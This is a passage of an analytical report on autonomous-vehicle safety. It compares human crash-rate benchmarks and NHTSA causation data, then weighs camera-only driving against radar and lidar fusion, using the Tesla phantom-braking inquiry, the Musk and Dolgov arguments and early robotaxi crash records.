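National averages are a poor benchmark for a car that drives in a few cities. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) cites differences in driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of a serious crash. Local benchmarks can also differ by a surprising amount. The table compares human drivers' injury crash rates per million miles from Teoh and colleagues and from Waymo. The middle column is the IIHS rate divided by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and Waymo corrects for this.

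| City | IIHS, police-reported | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure for injury crashes by human drivers is still 3.6 times IIHS's, probably because IIHS used whole urban areas, while Waymo used counties and then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The two figures also cover different years.

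A car with three injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would have 55% fewer such crashes than Waymo's benchmark drivers and 60% more than the corrected IIHS ones. Waymo's method is better in principle, because a taxi that works mostly downtown should be compared with the people who drive there. It also makes Waymo look better, though the company publishes the mileage data that others need to check the comparison. For a Tesla whose owner mostly drives between suburbs, the lower IIHS benchmark would be fairer.

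Small crash counts also make comparisons with human drivers unreliable. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but the Waymo rate was based on two crashes.

### Which drivers

Self-driving cars are usually compared with all drivers, including those who are drunk, sleepy or busy with a phone. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer, "on a limited scale", than drivers who can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive.

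Nobody has a good crash rate for sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. If impaired drivers cover a share p of the miles and account for a share c of the deaths, the rate for everyone else is

(overall rate) × (1 − c)/(1 − p).

If p is 2% and c is 30%, the American death rate of 1.02 would fall to 0.73 for the other drivers, making the target 29% stricter. For crashes of all kinds, where the share due to incapacity is nearer 10%, the same calculation lowers the rate by only 8%. So the choice between all drivers and sober drivers as the benchmark matters much more for deaths than for crashes overall.

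Drivers of new cars are another stricter comparison group, since their cars have features such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, but 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the latest cars make about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver. They are the relevant comparison for a buyer choosing between a new camera-only self-driving car and a new car they would drive themselves.

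Professional drivers would be the natural comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo says no public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. The nearest evidence comes from FMCSA, the American agency that regulates lorries. It reports that crash investigators recorded control errors, sleep and illness less often for lorry drivers than for car drivers, but speeding more often. These figures are shares of crashes, so they do not show that professionals crash less per mile.

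### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones. British courts already apply a similar test to people, who commit careless driving when they fall below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Someone who crashes while reading a text message fails that test, but the crash still counts toward the human average. The Act therefore holds machines to much the same standard as the law holds people, though people often fall short of it without being punished.

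UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, puts numbers on the same idea. In its guidance, a model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a vehicle cutting in is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. From 60 mph this driver stops in about 86 metres. American road engineers design for a slower driver, who needs 173 metres, so that the road suits nearly everyone. The regulation assumes a quick driver in order to set a demanding standard for the automated system.

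*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, lists the ability to perceive a risk in time as part of what makes a model driver "careful". A camera-only car could easily meet the braking times and still fail this requirement in fog.

### Waymo's ever-watchful driver

Waymo built a stricter driver model and called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain how the company uses it and concede that nobody drives like this all the time, because every driver sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something.

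Waymo's researchers fitted the NIEON model's reaction times to recordings of real drivers, measuring from the moment another road user does something surprising. They then simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcomes. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, NIEON took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake and prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk.

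Waymo tests its software on dangerous situations drawn from human crashes and near-crashes, its own driving logs and expert judgement. It stages many of them on a test track and replays the sensor recordings in simulation. Waymo groups the situations by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, so that good results with cars don't hide bad ones with cyclists. The software has to do about as well as NIEON or better in every group, but not in every case.

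The test does not estimate a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the situations by how often they happen. It also leaves out sensor failures. It covers only emergencies that somebody else starts, so a car that passes could still drive past a stopped school bus.

The 84% figure supports the argument from human drivers, because it suggests that ordinary eyes, in a sober driver who is looking the right way, are enough to prevent most of the harm in these crashes. But the model assumes that the driver is watching the hazard, so it shows little about hazards that are hard to see.

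### How much crashing comes from poor sight

The best data on this question come from 2005 to 2007, when NHTSA sent investigators to crash scenes, usually before the police had cleared them. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018) summarises 5,470 of these crashes, which represent about 2.2 million nationwide. In 94% of them the investigators assigned the "critical reason" to a driver. The critical reason is only the last failure in a chain, so NHTSA warns against reading this figure as the share of crashes that human error causes, as advocates of automation often do.

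The full report, NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), breaks down the drivers' errors. The table regroups its categories and shows each group as a share of the crashes in which the critical reason was attributed to a driver.

| Last error before the crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not look, or looked and did not see | 20.3% |
| Distracted or daydreaming | 17.7% |
| Other failure to recognise a hazard | 2.5% |
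| Too fast for the conditions or the bend | 13.3% |
| Misjudged a gap, or what someone else would do | 7.7% |
| Other bad decisions, such as illegal manoeuvres | 13.0% |
| Poor control of the car | 10.3% |
| Asleep, ill or otherwise incapacitated | 7.1% |
| Other or unknown | 7.9% |

The first three rows are the "recognition errors", about 41% of the total. Decision errors make up about 34% and performance errors about 10%.

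Few of these crashes were clearly due to poor sight. Investigators gave glare as the critical reason in about 9,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, and fog, rain or snow in about 2,000, which together make up one crash in 200. The true share must be higher, because the largest row in the table mixes drivers who never looked with drivers who looked and missed something. If every crash in that row were a failure of eyesight, poor sight would account for about a fifth of all crashes. Some of the drivers who went too fast for the conditions may also have failed to see how bad they were.

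The survey left out the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., when the roads are dark and drunk drivers are common, and it included only crashes where an ambulance came and a car needed a tow. It also predates most smartphones and the rule that made electronic stability control standard. Distraction has probably become more common since then, and loss of control less common.

### A third of crashes

IIHS used the same survey to estimate how many crashes better perception alone would prevent. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) looked at every driver error that contributed to a crash, not only the last one. They removed crashes in which the only type of error was failing to perceive something (23%) and crashes involving a driver who was drunk, asleep, ill or otherwise incapacitated (10%), which left 67%. Many of the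 remaining crashes involved bad decisions (41% of all crashes), poor control (23%) or wrong predictions about other people (17%), and a crash could involve more than one of these. Speeding contributed to 23%.

A driver who speeds while looking at a phone stays in the 67%, because a car with perfect vision could still crash if it speeds. In the talk *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller (2022) gave the example of a 1993 Toyota Camry that came down a wet bend at about the 40 mph limit. The car, whose rear tyres had no tread left, skidded on a quarter of an inch of standing water and hit a utility pole. Sharper sight would have helped only if the driver had also understood the danger and slowed down.

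The estimate rests on generous assumptions. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), it assumes that every vehicle on the road is automated, that the sensors work perfectly and that nothing malfunctions. As long as people still drive most cars, their mistakes will also cause crashes involving automated ones. In the Waymo data, the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

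The industry objected to a different assumption, that automated cars would otherwise decide and react as people do. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, compared it to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. According to Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, the coalition replied that machines have a huge advantage in controlling the car, and that no developer had even hinted at letting riders put speed before safety. The coalition thought automated cars could avoid some 72% of crashes if such design choices were included, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020).

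The two sides disagree less than their numbers suggest. IIHS's figure of only a third of crashes prevented applies if automated cars drive too much like people. The coalition's point about speed is less convincing now, though, because in October 2025 Tesla gave FSD (Supervised) a faster driving style called "Mad Max", the kind of preference that worried Mueller. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues also question whether automated cars can avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

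### Beating the average without better eyes

Suppose a car avoids a share a of the crashes that people have, and adds new crashes of its own equal to a share n of the human total. Its crash rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

R = 1 − a + n.

If a is 0.33, the car crashes less often than the average driver as long as it adds fewer than one new crash for every three that people have now. This leaves a lot of room for imperfect cameras. If a camera-only car crashed ten times as often as people do in glare, fog, rain and snow, then by the survey's count this would add about 4.5% to total crashes, and R would still be about 0.72.

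So a camera-only car that never gets tired, drunk or distracted could be safer than the average driver without seeing any better than a person. I give this more weight than any other consequence of the human example, with two reservations. The 33% depends on the software recognising what the cameras record at least as reliably as an attentive person would, which is the extraction premise. The safety advantage is also probably smaller for deaths than for crashes in general, because so many people die at night, when it is hardest to see.

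To have only a tenth of the average driver's crashes, a car has to avoid most of the mistakes that people make while wide awake and looking at the road. Many of those are bad decisions, and a developer can fix some of them, such as speeding, without a new sensor. Others happen because the driver could not see in time. Human driving cannot show that cameras would be enough in those cases, because human sight failed in them, and Dolgov expects cameras to fall short there too. At most, the human example supports the claim that cameras could match a driver like NIEON, who always drives as well as a good driver does at their best.

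### What people demand of machines

In practice, the public expects automated cars to drive better than the average person. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complained in 2026 that people had expected automated cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

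Some drivers have good reason to demand a car that is safer than the average human driver. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, notes that most drivers think they are better than average, and concludes that "safer than a human driver" may not satisfy them. Some of them may be right about their driving. If nine drivers each have one crash in a given distance and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine out of ten are better than average. A careful, sober person who switched to a car exactly as safe as the average driver would take on more risk.

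Teoh and colleagues similarly say of their own result that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe". Human driving is not banned after a single death, but they recall that two earlier self-driving programmes ended after one incident each. Uber's stopped after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's after a car dragged an injured woman in 2023.

Regulators act in much the same way. California took Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 because cars had entered closed lanes, although nobody had been hurt and Waymo's overall crash record was far better than that of human drivers. There is a good argument for this strictness. The police can fine a person who responds wrongly to a school bus, but when Waymo's software made that mistake, more than 3,000 cars had the same fault and any of them could repeat it.

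Waymo says its crash statistics show a benefit compared with the present state of the roads, but it doesn't claim they settle whether a car is safe enough. It says it decides that through a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the developer puts together before release.

Courts judge one crash at a time, so a manufacturer's average safety record helps it less there. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation.

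## Whether radar and lidar help or interfere

The example of human drivers leaves open whether a car with good cameras would be safer with radar and lidar as well. Musk has said that adding them would make the car more dangerous. Engineers can test this claim more directly than the argument from human drivers, by adding or removing a sensor and measuring the difference.

### Musk's case against more sensors

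In April 2021, a month before Tesla began to leave radar out of its cars, Musk asked on Twitter which sensor to believe when radar and vision disagree. He answered that vision has "much more precision" and that Tesla should "double down on vision" (quoted in InsideEVs). According to 42HOW (2021), he added that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar, so radar must improve the overall signal enough to be worth integrating.

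In a talk that June, Karpathy showed recordings of radar repeatedly losing and reacquiring a car that was braking hard, and of a Tesla slowing down because of a radar echo from a bridge. Musk had already told Electrek's editor privately that a car would be safer with vision alone than with vision and radar, because "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Electrek published the messages in *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025).

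Musk extended the claim to lidar in August 2025. Uber's chief executive had said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that he thought this was right but could be proven wrong. Teslarati reports that Musk replied, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He said the resulting ambiguity was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later carried passengers on freeways, and California stopped that service in 2026 because cars had entered closed lanes.

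The fact that cameras produce more bits than radar is a weak argument against using radar. Most of a camera's data describes sky, tarmac and buildings, and the amount of data is a poor measure of how useful it is to a driver. In fog, a single radar reading can show how fast the car is closing on something ahead when millions of grey pixels cannot.

Musk's argument from engineering effort is better. Miller quotes his rule that "the best part is no part", since a missing part costs nothing and cannot fail. Miller also describes what Karpathy called a "data engine", in which Tesla finds situations that its software handles badly, collects similar examples from customers' cars, retrains the network and sends it back to the fleet. Every one of those cars needs any sensor that the network relies on, so an expensive sensor means a smaller fleet and fewer examples.

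Extra sensors also use computing power. *PRIX* (2025) argues that processing camera and lidar data leaves less of it for planning, and presents a camera-only planner that is smaller and faster than multi-sensor ones. These are good reasons for a carmaker to leave out a sensor that adds little, but they don't show that the sensor does harm.

### Combining two measurements

The standard answer to Musk's question is to believe both sensors, each in proportion to its reliability. Suppose the cameras put the car ahead at 52 metres and the radar puts it at 49. The typical error (the standard deviation) is 2 metres for the cameras and 1 metre for the radar. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by one over the square of its error:

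d = (52/2² + 49/1²)/(1/2² + 1/1²) = 49.6 metres.

The typical error of this estimate is

σ = 1/√(1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.89 metres,

which is smaller than the radar's error alone. The cameras have a fifth of the weight and still help. A much worse sensor would have a weight close to zero and would help very little, but it would not make the estimate worse. A Kalman filter, which engineers have used for decades, repeats this calculation many times a second and treats its own previous estimate, moved forward in time, as another reading. The AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, whom Electrek quotes, made the same point in reply to Musk, saying that every channel has noise "but redundancy reduces uncertainty".

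The calculation assumes that the software knows how reliable each sensor is. Suppose fog raises the cameras' typical error to 10 metres, but the software still assumes 2 metres and gives them a fifth of the weight. The combined error is then

√(0.2² × 10² + 0.8² × 1²) = 2.15 metres,

more than twice the error of the radar alone. With these weights, fusion does harm whenever the cameras' true error exceeds 3 metres. With the correct weights, the error would be just under 1 metre even in the fog. So Musk is right that a second sensor can make a car's estimate worse, and the cause is a wrong belief about the sensor's reliability.

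Combining two sensors also helps less when they share errors. If two independent sensors each have a typical error of 2 metres, their average has an error of 1.41 metres. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because road spray obscures both the camera and the lidar, the average has an error of 1.90 metres, only slightly better than either sensor alone. Software that assumes the errors are independent would still use the 1.41 figure, and the car might follow the vehicle ahead too closely.

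### When one sensor reports an obstacle and the other does not

Averaging radar and camera readings doesn't help when the radar detects something stationary ahead and the cameras show an empty road. Forward radars of the kind Tesla removed could hardly measure height, so a bridge looked much like a stopped lorry on radar.

Suppose that 10,000 such echoes include 10 stopped vehicles. On a clear day, the camera software overlooks 5% of the vehicles and correctly reports a clear road for 99% of the harmless echoes. The two sensors disagree about 9,890 harmless echoes and, on average, half a vehicle. A car that braked at every disagreement would brake falsely almost 20,000 times for each vehicle the cameras missed. Tesla's decision to trust the cameras makes sense under these conditions.

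Now suppose fog makes the software miss 90% of the vehicles, and a newer radar that measures height filters out all but 10 of the harmless echoes. The sensors would disagree about nine real vehicles and about ten harmless echoes, so nearly half of the disagreements would involve real dangers. Whether the car should brake when the sensors disagree therefore depends on the weather and the quality of the radar. This fits Musk's concession in 2021 that a very high-resolution radar would improve on vision alone. Electrek's editor sent him examples of such radars at the time and got no reply. Waymo's cars now carry six high-definition radars.

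### How fusion software fails, and how developers repair it

In most current systems, each sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into features, and another network combines the features on a shared map. This second network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor, so if it was trained mostly on clean data, it may give too much weight to a bad signal.

Musk's "sensor contention" is a real fault. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that corrupted data from one sensor can lower leading fusion systems' scores by 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard test of scene labelling. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) likewise warns that a fused system with one failing sensor may do worse than a single working sensor.

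Developers can also reduce this fault. The system in *Perception Beyond the Visible* estimates when each sensor is unreliable, and it lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure, while a strong competitor lost about 5. *SARFusion* (2026) describes software that chooses whether to use the camera, the lidar or both for each object. When one sensor fails, the design in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) passes on the other's features without fusion. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) reports that researchers tested fusion systems against ten kinds of damage and found that robustness depends strongly on the fusion method.

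Sometimes the camera interferes. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that adding a camera to detectors that already combined lidar and radar improved detection in normal weather, but brought little gain or made the results worse in bad weather. Snow, rain or fog hid the whole camera image in 9 of the 58 recordings they used, and part of the image in another 28.

They then trained a small network to estimate a reliability R, between 0 and 1, for each part of the image, and multiplied the camera's features by 0.2 + 0.8R. Features from snow-covered parts keep only a fifth of their strength, and features from clear parts keep all of it. With this change, adding the camera raised detection scores by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. The earlier result is therefore not a reason to remove cameras from cars, and the same reasoning applies to radar.

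### Tests of one system with and without a sensor

Lidar detectors perform much better than camera detectors on public benchmarks, especially at long range. But the detectors also differ in design, so a better test would change only the sensor.

Adding lidar to a camera can make little difference. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, built two versions of a driving model for roadworks, one with a camera and one with a camera and lidar. On 211 simulated routes in clear weather, fog and storms, the camera version scored 63.0 out of 100 for its driving and the lidar version scored 64.4. Two other driving models, SimLingo and TransFuser++, scored 59.3 and 26.1 on the same routes, so the choice of model mattered more than the lidar. The lidar version used a cautious form of fusion that limits the lidar's influence, which may also have limited its benefit.

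*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gave a planner the true state of the simulated scene, which is better information than any real sensor could supply. The planner had no large advantage over a model that had to perceive the scene for itself. The researchers suggest that images may contain useful cues beyond a list of objects and positions. Better sensing would have improved the driving very little in these tests. Similarly, Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed lanes came from misunderstanding things its sensors had detected.

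Lidar matters more than cameras for locating objects. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 85.2% of its normal detection score when the researchers cut off all its cameras and 67.3% when they cut off the lidar. It relied more on lidar even though they had prepared it for losing sensors by switching them off at random during training. A detector designed for cameras from the start would probably have done better than this one did without lidar.

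In bad weather, lidar and radar together do clearly better than either alone. *CoReQ* (2026) tested them separately and together on V2X-R, a simulated data set in which vehicles and roadside units share what they detect. The looser score in the table counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 50%, and the stricter one requires 70%.

| Sensors | Fog, 50% overlap | Fog, 70% overlap | Snow, 50% overlap | Snow, 70% overlap |
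|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 63.9 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 52.2 |
| Radar only | 74.8 | 48.4 | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 83.6 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 69.9 |

Radar was better at finding objects, and lidar was better at locating them precisely. Together they beat the better single sensor by at least 8 points in every column. If conflict between sensors generally did more harm than good, the combination would have scored lower than one of the sensors alone. The test did not include cameras, so it doesn't measure how much a camera-only car would gain from adding radar or lidar.

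*FogDrive* (2026) provides a closer test by adding radar to a camera-and-lidar detector in synthetic fog. Radar helped at every fog density, but it helped most in moderate fog and least in dense fog, which is the opposite of what the usual argument for radar predicts. The simulated radar faced forward and covered only 43.4% of the objects in range, which probably limited its benefit.

For night driving, *SAMFusion* (2025) compares several sets of sensors that include a gated camera, which sends out flashes of light and opens its shutter only when they return from a chosen distance. Detection was best with an ordinary camera, the gated camera, lidar and radar together, and the extra sensors helped most with pedestrians in low light.

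None of these experiments counted crashes. A camera-only car can slow down or stop in fog, so extra sensors may let a car drive faster or keep going without reducing its crash rate by much. They matter most for safety when the software fails to detect how little the cameras can see, a problem NHTSA is investigating in Teslas.

### The inquiry into unexpected braking

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 looks like a natural experiment, and a US investigation gives some evidence of the result. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints about what drivers called "phantom braking" over nine months, beginning at about the time Tesla started leaving out radar.

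NHTSA closed the inquiry, which eventually covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In a typical complaint, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 11 feet per second squared, about what American engineers assume for a driver stopping for an obstacle. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency found no collisions and cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the inquiry.

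NHTSA wrote that some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition" from radar and vision to vision alone in mid-2021. This is the strongest official evidence that removing radar made the cars worse, at least for a while. Many drivers also reported that the braking happened on sunny roads with shadows across them. A shadow can fool a camera but returns no radar echo, so a well-designed fusion system could have used the radar to overrule the cameras.

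The evidence has other explanations, though. Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by the day the inquiry opened, but the rise coincided with a Tesla recall and with news coverage that would have prompted owners to complain. The new vision software was also immature. Isolating the radar's effect would require comparing cars with and without it that ran equally developed software, and the agency's summary does not include that comparison.

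Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce false braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla achieved this without bringing radar back, so using cameras alone does not inevitably cause frequent false braking. Complaint counts are a rough measure, because owners may get used to a fault or stop reporting it.

The inquiry includes almost no information about missed obstacles. Software that brakes less readily produces fewer false alarms but may also react to fewer real hazards, so a fall in phantom braking could come from better vision or from a higher threshold for braking. In July 2024 NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for the speeds and decelerations in 148 recordings that it had judged to be false slowdowns, but the closing summary has no comparable figures for hazards the cars failed to detect. NHTSA also states in the summary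 that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that some engineers were "aghast" at Tesla's decision to remove radar and sought advice on how to talk Musk out of it. The Post interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, and reported more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar from new cars and began disabling it in older ones. These people were well placed to know, but their impressions are not a measure of crash rates.

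### Dolgov's argument

Dolgov made the most developed case for extra sensors in August 2026, in a talk to young founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He grants that vision is enough to match human drivers, and CleanTechnica quotes him as saying that more sensors bring "higher performance" but also "higher complexity". He disagrees with Musk about whether vision is enough for cars that have to be far safer than human drivers.

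Both men describe reliability in "nines", and Dolgov estimates that each nine takes about ten times more effort than the last. He thinks weak sensing makes progress level off before a car reaches the reliability it needs.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous software errors per million miles, and each tenfold increase in effort removes 90% of those that remain. Suppose also that hazards the sensors cannot detect cause one dangerous event per million miles in a camera-only car and 0.1 in a car that also has radar and lidar.

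| Relative effort | Software errors per million miles | Total, cameras only | Total, with radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

At the start the two cars differ by about 1%, too little for a demonstration to reveal. By the end the camera-only car has more than five times as many dangerous events, and improving its software further would hardly help. The result depends entirely on how often cameras miss something that radar or lidar would detect. If they did so 0.01 times per million miles instead of once, the camera-only curve would flatten so late that it might not matter. Dolgov's talk supports the shape of the curve but doesn't give this rate.

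He offers examples instead. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the cameras recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Other recordings show people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. According to Electrek, he also showed a Waymo car with a tree branch caught on it that the wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. He said the sensors are "not backups to each other", because each has its own encoder and the software fuses their data into one view.

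The dust storm is good evidence that lidar can detect things cameras can't. It doesn't show that a camera-only car would have hit the pedestrian, since a cautious one would have slowed or stopped, and a human driver couldn't have seen the pedestrian either. The branch is a stronger example, because a human driver can get out and remove it, while a driverless car with a covered camera needs another way to see or a person to help. More cameras with overlapping views would also solve part of that problem.

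Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its experience makes it clear that cameras are not enough. But its cars drove all of those miles with lidar and radar, so the record can't show how they would have done without them. Waymo says its detailed maps also help in poor visibility. The record is still strong evidence against Musk's claim that extra sensors make a car dangerous. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

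Waymo could provide much better evidence by replaying its recordings through software trained on cameras alone and publishing how often that software missed something important. Both Waymo and Tesla have a commercial interest in the answer, since Waymo has spent years building cars around lidar and Tesla has sold millions of cars without it, telling buyers that the cars would one day drive themselves.

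### Cost and the choices of other companies

Finally, Dolgov argues that a company that rejects lidar for its price is relying on a number with "a fairly short shelf life". He says each generation of Waymo's hardware, now in its sixth, has cost far less than the one before. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car will soon cost about $60,000, which would leave Tesla with a cost advantage of about $20,000. Waymo has not confirmed this. If a robotaxi lasts for 300,000 miles, $20,000 comes to about 7 cents a mile, a small part of a taxi fare. A private owner pays the whole sum at the start and drives far less, so the cost argument is much stronger for the cars Tesla sells than for a taxi service.

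Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, developed one system that drives with cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. It combines them after each has formed its own picture of the road. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Mobileye can then test each system over thousands of hours instead of testing the combination over hundreds of millions. But if even one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as an error in a shared map, both fail about once in a million hours.

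Chinese carmakers have both dropped and added lidar. XPeng began to drop it from new models in 2024 but kept radar. BYD extended driver assistance to most of its range in 2025, using cameras and radar on its cheaper cars and adding lidar to more expensive ones. Xiaomi made lidar standard on its 2026 SU7 saloon, after selling earlier basic versions without it. Baidu uses several kinds of sensor in its driverless taxis.

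Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2 model from late 2026, alongside cameras and radar. Volvo had made lidar a selling point of its EX90 but dropped it for the 2026 model year, citing the risk of relying on its supplier, Luminar, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Volvo's decision is therefore better evidence about the business of making lidar than about whether the sensor helps a car to drive.

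## The record of camera-only cars on the road

In 2026 Tesla's camera-only cars began carrying passengers with nobody inside to correct their mistakes, so crash records can start to show whether such a car drives as well as a person. Tesla has a much longer record from supervised cars. Waymo has the longest driverless record, but its cars also use lidar and radar. The strength of the evidence from each record depends first on how many miles it covers.

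### How many miles it takes to prove a crash rate

Suppose a fleet has crashes at a steady average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it has none in n miles is

e^(−λn).

Statisticians usually reject a crash rate if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/n, so a fleet with no crashes in n miles has shown only that its crash rate is below about 3/n.

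Tesla told investors in July 2026 that its driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. Even if the cars had no crashes at all, that distance would rule out only rates above about 8 crashes per million miles. In the IIHS study of Waymo, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles that would probably have been reported to the police. At that rate, they would have a 21% chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash.

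Comparing death rates takes far more driving. A car's makers would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the American rate a decade ago. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. At the 2026 rate of 1.02, the distance is 294 million miles. A single death raises the upper limit on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million.

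Minor crashes are much more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) also explains that the number of miles needed depends on the gap between the two rates. If a car's true rate is 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, as Waymo's was in the IIHS study, about 1.6 million miles would typically be enough to show that it is below the human rate of 4.06. A car only 10% better than people would need about 60 million miles.

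These formulas assume that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. Neither assumption quite holds for a fleet running the same software, because an update can give every car the same new fault on the same day. After a major update, miles driven on the old version are also weaker evidence of the new version's safety.

### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. Six months later, its head of AI told investors that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

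"Notable" has no fixed meaning in crash reporting, and the cars had crashed. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the reports companies must file with NHTSA. In the same month as the investor call, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new Tesla filings, including one for a collision that happened while a remote operator was in control. The claim is plausible only if "notable" means something like causing a serious injury, and 380,000 miles is much too short a distance to measure how often such crashes happen.

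The newsletter Motorhead puts the total distance driven by Tesla's driverless cars at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Tesla had reported 24 driverless crashes by then, including nine in August and six in September, which comes to about 12 per million miles. Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage, but these totals don't support that for the driverless cars. Nine of the crashes happened by the end of July and fifteen after, so the crash rate would have risen only if the fleet had already driven more than 750,000 miles by the end of July, about twice what Tesla had claimed nine days earlier.

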